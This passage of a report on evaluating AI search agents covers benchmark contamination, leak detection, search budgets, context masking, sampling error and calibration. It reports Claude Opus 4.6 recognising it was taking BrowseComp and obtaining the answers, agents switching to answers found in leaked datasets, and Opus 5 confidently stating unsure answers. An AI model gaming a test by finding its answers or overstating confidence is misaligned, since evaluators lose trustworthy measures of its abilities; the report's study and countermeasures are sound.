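| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | −30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 |

The paper describes the differences as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its own scores give a range of 14 to 36.

People found the two benchmarks about equally hard. The same group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions it tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones. The researchers conclude that answers to the LiveBrowseComp questions are no harder to find by searching, and that models do worse on them because they can't rely on memory.

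### Whether memory explains the lower scores

Memory probably explains some of the difference, but several results suggest that it can't explain all of it. The six models with closed-book results scored an average of 30 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. Their closed-book pass@4 averaged 26.1%, and their average accuracy on a single attempt must have been lower. So even if the agents lost every answer they could have given from memory, that would not account for all 30 points. Partial knowledge may explain some of the rest, since a model that can't name the novel may still know which chess federations publish their old teams.

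If memory were the main cause, we would also expect the models with the highest closed-book scores to fall furthest. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score, 44.5%, and fell by 32.4 points, but GLM 5.1 scored about half that and fell by 34.1 points.

The strongest counterexample is Glasseeker-9B, a small model that Pang and colleagues trained for search. It scored 61.6% on BrowseComp and 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp. This 30-point fall is about as large as those of the largest models, although a model with 9 billion parameters is unlikely to know many BrowseComp answers. In *DeepStress*, five specialised search agents, including Search-R1 and DR Tulu, answered 0% or 1% of BrowseComp-Plus without searching, and Qwen 3.5 9B answered only 5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions in CMASS.

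Poor indexing of recent pages is one possible cause. A search engine may not yet have indexed an obscure page from last month, or may rank it low because few other sites link to it. All 11 models used the same search service, so a gap in its coverage would have affected every score. The human results are evidence against this explanation, because people also had to find the recent pages. But people can use a film or sports database's own search form, which an agent limited to web search and page retrieval may be unable to do. A tester could check by searching for each page the question writers recorded as evidence. If the search service can't return a page even for a query that contains its title, the agent's failure on that question is weak evidence about its ability.

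The subjects of the questions may matter too. BrowseComp has been public since April 2025, so developers have had time to build training questions that resemble it. Fewer of these training questions would be about last month's earthquakes or software vulnerabilities.

The claim that the rankings change is less well supported than the claim about scores. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, and 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. With only 11 models, chance could produce a difference of that size. The correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp also depends heavily on one model. Calculated from the published scores, it is 0.77 for all 11 models and 0.92 without DeepSeek V3.2, which came last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp.

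The near-zero closed-book scores are the most valuable result because they mean that the agent had to find information for almost every right answer on LiveBrowseComp. This holds whatever the reasons for the lower scores.

### Training on the test

As more people use a benchmark, its questions and answers spread. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that papers, leaderboards, logs and repeated evaluations increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers. A developer that trains a model on recent web text may include them by accident. Some researchers also deliberately train agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions or on new questions derived from them, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note, so those agents need a different test.

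The clearest way to detect this kind of training is to write a new version of the benchmark, as similar as possible to the old one, and see whether scores fall. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a new version of a well-known set of grade-school maths problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on it. Researchers can't copy this method exactly for search questions, because each new question depends on different facts, which the model may know better or worse. LiveBrowseComp therefore can't show how much of the closed-book score on BrowseComp comes from memorised questions.

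Many benchmark authors put a distinctive marker, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can exclude the files from training. This works only if everyone who copies the questions also copies the marker. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found copies of two benchmarks from which third parties had removed the marker.

### Finding the test during a search

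Han and colleagues also coined the term "search-time contamination". They tested three of Perplexity's search products on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They then checked the logs for copies of each benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

The products retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In some logs, the model worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset, and switched to it. The official versions of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require users to request access, but other people had uploaded open copies.

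The leaked questions might be easier than the others, so higher accuracy on them would not prove that the leak helped. Han and colleagues therefore reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, a leak affecting 3.4% of the questions would raise the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point. This is small, but leading models sometimes differ by only a point or two.

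The check could miss leaks on other sites. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests later pages had helped. Some of those pages may have contained leaked answers, and others just useful information. The problem also depends on the search tool. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link.

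Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used six sets of medical questions to look for leaks anywhere on the web. They distinguished three degrees of exposure. In the mildest, the search results include a URL that looks related to a benchmark. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source but not its answer. In the most serious, the page contains both the question and the answer.

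Only pages that contained the answer helped consistently. The main test used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. The agent found pages with both the question and its answer for about 24% of the questions. It answered about 95% of these correctly, compared with 85% of the other questions. If the two groups were equally hard, the leak raised the total score by about 2.4 points. On the other five sets, the agent found the answer for between 1% and 8% of the questions.

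Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, but their evidence for that maximum is weak. It comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those without even the mildest exposure (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could have added only two percentage points even if it would have missed all three without the leak. On MedMCQA and on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent scored higher on the questions without exposure than on the full set, so the gap seems to reflect differences in difficulty as well as leaks.

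A high leak rate also does not always raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks are unlikely to have raised its score by more than a point or two. The same leak rate on a harder test could make the score meaningless.

### How Anthropic corrected a BrowseComp score

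According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's model recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and obtained the answers. Anthropic then improved its detection software, searched the logs again for what it calls unintended solutions, and found 11 more in the multi-agent runs. It blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a loss of three questions out of 1,266.

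For the best single-agent result, Anthropic found three further cases and marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If Anthropic had also marked all 11 multi-agent cases wrong instead of rerunning them, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.9%. A rerun better estimates what the model can do without the leak, while marking the answer wrong is simpler and gives the model no second attempt.

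The correction was small because the leaks affected few questions and the model could solve most of those anyway. But the first version of Anthropic's detection software missed all of these cases, and the improved version may have missed others. Memory is the larger concern for BrowseComp, since several models can answer at least a fifth of the questions without tools.

### Comparing the remedies

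Testers can block leaked pages, audit the logs, keep the questions private or keep writing fresh ones. These methods protect against different problems.

| Remedy | Knowing the facts | Training on the test | Finding the test online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | No protection | No protection | Stops access to known copies |
| Log audit | No protection | No protection | Finds many cases afterwards |
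| Private questions | No protection | Works while they stay private | Works while they stay private |
| Fresh questions | Works until models train on newer text | Works until models train on newer text | Works until copies appear online |

A blocklist takes little effort and can block a leaked answer before the agent sees it. Pang and colleagues block dataset pages on Hugging Face, GitHub repositories and any address that contains a benchmark's name. They apply the same rules to search queries and results, and run the agent's code in an isolated environment. However, a blocklist can't include a copy that nobody has noticed, and it may exclude useful pages. For example, blocking GitHub could remove the best source for a question about software.

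Log audits can find leaks on unexpected sites. Pang and colleagues count a leak only if a text pattern flags it and an LLM judge confirms that the page closely matches the question, which avoids penalising an agent for a chance overlap of words. Wang and colleagues' judge found 83% of the cases that people had identified in one medical set, so an audit can miss leaks. Auditors also need complete logs, which commercial products usually don't supply.

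Blocklists and transcript review work better together. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and had people check the ones it flagged. Anthropic's improved software later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Keeping questions private is a way to prevent leaks, but every test run still sends the questions to the model's provider and often sends parts of them to a search engine. Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread a benchmark beyond its original source. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find wrong reference answers, which matters for questions as error-prone as these. As a compromise, the questions and answers in CMASS are public, but Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues withhold the list of hops and score submitted runs themselves. This protects the measurement of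 evidence but not the final answers.

Only fresh questions address all three problems, and *Autonomous Research Agents* reports the argument that they are the only durable solution. But questions become less protective as they age. LiveBrowseComp's questions concern facts from early 2026, so a model trained on later text may know some of them. The benchmark's files are also on Hugging Face. Someone has to keep writing new questions, which is expensive when each one needs a writer and several reviewers. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare, because the editions may differ in difficulty.

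Keeping questions fresh also makes a test harder to repeat. A fixed document collection stops an agent from finding the test online, provided the collection contains no copy of the test and the agent can't reach the web another way. But an old collection can't contain evidence for new facts. Testers who want fresh questions and repeatable results would have to assemble a new collection for each new set of questions. They could then rerun older agents on it to compare them with newer ones. They would still need to run every model without tools, because each new model may know more of the answers than the last.

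## How search budget, agent software and sample size change a score

Even with fresh questions and a fixed document collection, a tester must decide how long the agent may search, what its software does with the results and how many questions to ask. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between rival models.

### Reasoning effort

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting or answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran two sizes of the model at each setting on BrowseComp-Plus, using the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

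| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Low | 13.4% | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Medium | 29.9% | 41.3% | 13.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | High | 34.6% | 49.3% | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Low | 24.9% | 22.5% | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Medium | 37.6% | 43.5% | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | High | 42.9% | 52.6% | 18.4 |

The larger model scores higher at every effort setting, but on a leaderboard that compared its low-effort score with the smaller model's high-effort score, the smaller model would lead by almost ten points. Some of the gain from higher effort may come from the extra searches.

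Each additional right answer also takes more searches as effort increases. Moving the 20B model from low to medium effort took about 71 more searches per additional right answer, and moving it from medium to high took about 218.

More reasoning can lower a score. Anthropic turned off Claude Opus 4.6's thinking mode for BrowseComp because the model did better without it. Raising its total token limit from 1 million to 10 million did help, mainly on very hard questions, but a higher limit didn't help the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

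### Opening documents and handing in the answer

The documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words. The tool for opening them in full raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about eight points, but it helps only if the model uses it. GPT-4.1 opened 1.85 documents per question. Qwen3-32B opened only 0.27 per question, and its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 11.7%, a gain of 11 questions out of 830.

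Software can also lose a finished answer. In earlier DRACO tests, Anthropic had its models mark the start and end of a report with tags. At high effort, the models sometimes left the tags out, and the grading software scored complete reports as empty. Anthropic now has the model save its report to a file.

### What the agent keeps in view

A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Context management means choosing what an agent keeps when its history outgrows that window or becomes cluttered. One method is compaction, in which the model replaces its history with a summary. Another is masking, in which the software replaces old search results with a short placeholder.

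Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tested masking on models with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters. Their software masked tool results from before the five latest turns, but kept all the model's reasoning and a record of every tool call. The agent could reopen any page it had already found. Some of the results follow. AgentIR, which appears in them, is a dense retriever trained for search agents.

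| Model and search tool | Benchmark | No masking | Masking | Change in points | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, BM25 | BrowseComp-Plus | 28.9% | 35.5% | +6.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 | 57.7 |
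| Tongyi DeepResearch, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, live web | GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the history contains. With a weak retriever, it holds little useful evidence, so masking the rest helps only moderately. Masking helps most when a good retriever has found the evidence but the model can't pick it out from everything else. The strongest models can already ignore irrelevant text, and masking sometimes removes a result they would have used.

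The starting score only roughly predicts the gain, though, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash began above 80% and still gained almost four points. Masking also leaves room for a longer search, so some of the gains may come from the extra tool calls. Comparing the two conditions with the same number of calls would show how much.

Without masking, the researchers' software scored 11 to 13 points higher than the best published results for three pairs of model and retriever. This gap is about as large as the biggest gain from masking, although differences in judging may account for part of the gap.

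Vuong and colleagues' harness, CORE, returns only the most relevant snippet of each passage and lets the agent ask for the surrounding text. If a later search finds the same snippet, CORE shows a short reference to it instead of repeating it. In their tests of three models on three benchmarks, CORE had higher accuracy than two other harnesses in all nine comparisons.

### One agent or several

Anthropic's multi-agent test of Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp used an orchestrator, an agent that can't search and only assigns work to other agents. Each of those agents has its own context window, so no single window has to hold the whole search. Newer models also score higher when run as teams. The middle two rows come from R&D World's table and the others from Anthropic.

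| Model | Reported | One agent | Several agents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | 83.73% | 86.57% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 |

The Opus 5 scores come from a pre-release configuration, and Anthropic recommends using them only to compare the setups. Ten agents saw the full question, worked at the same time and sent one another messages. Each could use up to 1 million tokens, so the team had the same 10-million-token limit as the single agent in the largest run. Anthropic estimates that the team finished 5.9 times faster than that agent. The team cost more, because cost rose with the number of agents.

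A team of agents may do better because its members share what they find, or because it makes more attempts. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing the team's answers with the most common answers from ten agents that can't communicate.

### Accuracy against cost

A system can often score higher by using more searches, more reasoning or more agents, so a fair comparison plots accuracy against cost. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives an example from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of economically useful work. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 at $2.03 per task, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.54. On these figures, Opus 5 is both better and cheaper than Fable 5. The choice between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depends on whether two points are worth an extra 49 cents per task.

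Google's estimates of $1 to $7 per task are a reasonable guide to the current cost of deep research. Tests of strong agents on the live web can cost about as much. According to Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Fable 5 cost $580.87 for 100 tasks in June 2026, or $5.81 each. It completed 80 of them, so each success cost $7.26. These tasks are only partly research, since they include filling in forms and handling downloads. The 15-search runs on MoNaCo cost much less, at about four cents per question.

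The bill also depends on how the software handles the agent's history. In the earlier example of 22 searches, the model processes about 648,000 tokens of search results, but only 56,000 are new. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so processing them all at full price would cost $5.18. But providers discount text they have recently processed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the discount as 98%, which lowers the cost to about $0.54.

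Masking can raise this bill even though the model processes fewer tokens. The discount normally applies only to text before the first change, and masking an old result changes the text. If the software keeps the five latest results, the model processes about 256,000 tokens in total, but about 230,000 of them are at full price, for $1.84. CORE avoids this by never editing earlier text.

Published costs can therefore rest on different assumptions. In its BrowseComp charts, Anthropic uses the amounts billed for Opus 5 but estimates some of the other models' costs by assuming that the discount applied.

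### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% on the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions in CMASS. The 95% margin of error for that score is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 80), or about 8 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 93%.

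| Questions | Benchmark of that size | 95% margin at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | BrowseComp-Plus part of CMASS | 7.8 points |
| 100 | xbench-DeepSearch | 7.0 points |
| 335 | LiveBrowseComp | 3.8 points |
| 830 | BrowseComp-Plus | 2.4 points |
| 1,266 | BrowseComp | 2.0 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Repeating the test on the same questions helps less, because it averages out luck within each question but doesn't make the sample more varied. If a system always answers the same 60 of the 80 questions correctly and has a 40% chance on each of the other 20, its expected accuracy is 85%. Averaging four runs reduces the margin from 7.8 to 6.3 percentage points, and more runs can't reduce it below 5.7.

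The margin of error also does not account for mistakes in the reference answers or bias in the judge, and adding more questions of the same kind would not remove either.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, the ones that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. A paired comparison counts only the disagreements. If system A alone is right on *b* questions and system B alone on *c*, the difference in accuracy and its 95% margin are

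$$\frac{b-c}{n}\ \pm\ \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the masking study, Qwen3.5-35B's gain of 11.7 points is a net 97 questions out of 830. Zhang and colleagues report that masking fixed about three questions for every one it broke, which implies roughly 146 fixed and 49 broken. The margin of error on the gain is then 3.2 points, but would be 4.4 if the two scores came from separate groups of questions. For gpt-oss-120B, fixes and breaks were about equal, so masking changed the result on many questions even though the score changed by only 0.1 points.

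The evidence that masking lowers scores is much weaker. Tongyi DeepResearch lost 1.1 points, or nine of 830 questions. The GAIA percentages match a set of 103 questions, so gpt-oss-120B's 4.8-point loss is a net loss of five questions. Even if only those five answers changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time.

Opus 4.6's multi-agent gain on BrowseComp is 2.8 points, or a net 36 questions. If the two setups disagreed on only 60 questions, the margin of error is 1.2 points and the gain is clearly more than chance. If they disagreed on 300, the margin is 2.7 points and the gain barely exceeds it. Readers need results for each question to know how many the setups disagreed on.

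### Repeated attempts and pass@4

Because pass@4 gives a system four chances at each question, comparing it with another system's single attempt can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | Single attempt | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.0% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.3% | 72.4% |

Opus 4.6 scores higher on both measures, but comparing Opus 4.5's pass@4 score with Opus 4.6's single-attempt score would make the older model look 4.4 points better.

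Repeated attempts also show whether failures are due to luck. If each attempt by Opus 4.6 had an independent 68% chance of success on every task, its pass@4 would be about 99%. Its actual pass@4 was 73.4%, so it usually failed the same tasks again.

Testers should choose the settings before they see the scores. If they try several and publish the best result, they will tend to pick one that scored well by luck.

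### Calibration

A system that is wrong 15% of the time is more useful if it shows which answers are doubtful. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives answers 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

BrowseComp's prompt asks for a confidence percentage with each answer. To calculate the calibration error, testers group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a system answers 100 questions:

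| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0 |

Chen and colleagues use the measure from Humanity's Last Exam, which squares the gaps, averages them by group size and takes the square root:

$$\sqrt{0.5\times30^2+0.3\times10^2+0.2\times0^2}\approx 22\text{ points}$$

A user could reasonably distrust this system's 30% answers, but its 90% answers are no more reliable than its 70% ones.

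Two systems with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. On BrowseComp-Plus with the dense retriever, Claude Opus 4 answered 36.1% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 35.4%, but their calibration errors were 12.8% and 54.7%. GPT-4.1 must often have been highly confident in wrong answers. Opening whole documents made it more accurate but barely changed its calibration error, which was then 54.3%. GPT-5 had the lowest calibration error, 9.1%.

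A system can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. One that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has an error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to trust. Overconfidence remains a problem in newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

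### What a published score should include

Readers need the following details to interpret a score:

- **Model:** the exact version, the date of the test and the reasoning effort.
- **Search:** the retriever or search service, the document collection, and how much of each result the model sees.
- **Software:** the harness, the other tools, the method of context management and the number of agents.
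- **Limits:** the maximum tokens, tool calls and time per question, and how the grader treats a run that reaches them.
- **Cost:** the average cost and time per question across all agents, with the prices and discounts assumed.
- **Questions and runs:** the number of questions, any exclusions, the number of runs, and whether the score is an average, a best attempt or pass@4.
- **Uncertainty:** the margin of error and, where possible, the result for each question, so that others can make paired comparisons.
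- **Grading and leaks:** the judge and its prompt, the closed-book score, the blocked sites and the treatment of leaked answers.

Anthropic reports many of these details for Opus 5's BrowseComp results, including the tools, the token limits, the judge and the point at which compaction starts. But the runs behind its chart of accuracy at different token limits used an unreleased effort setting, so outsiders could not repeat them.
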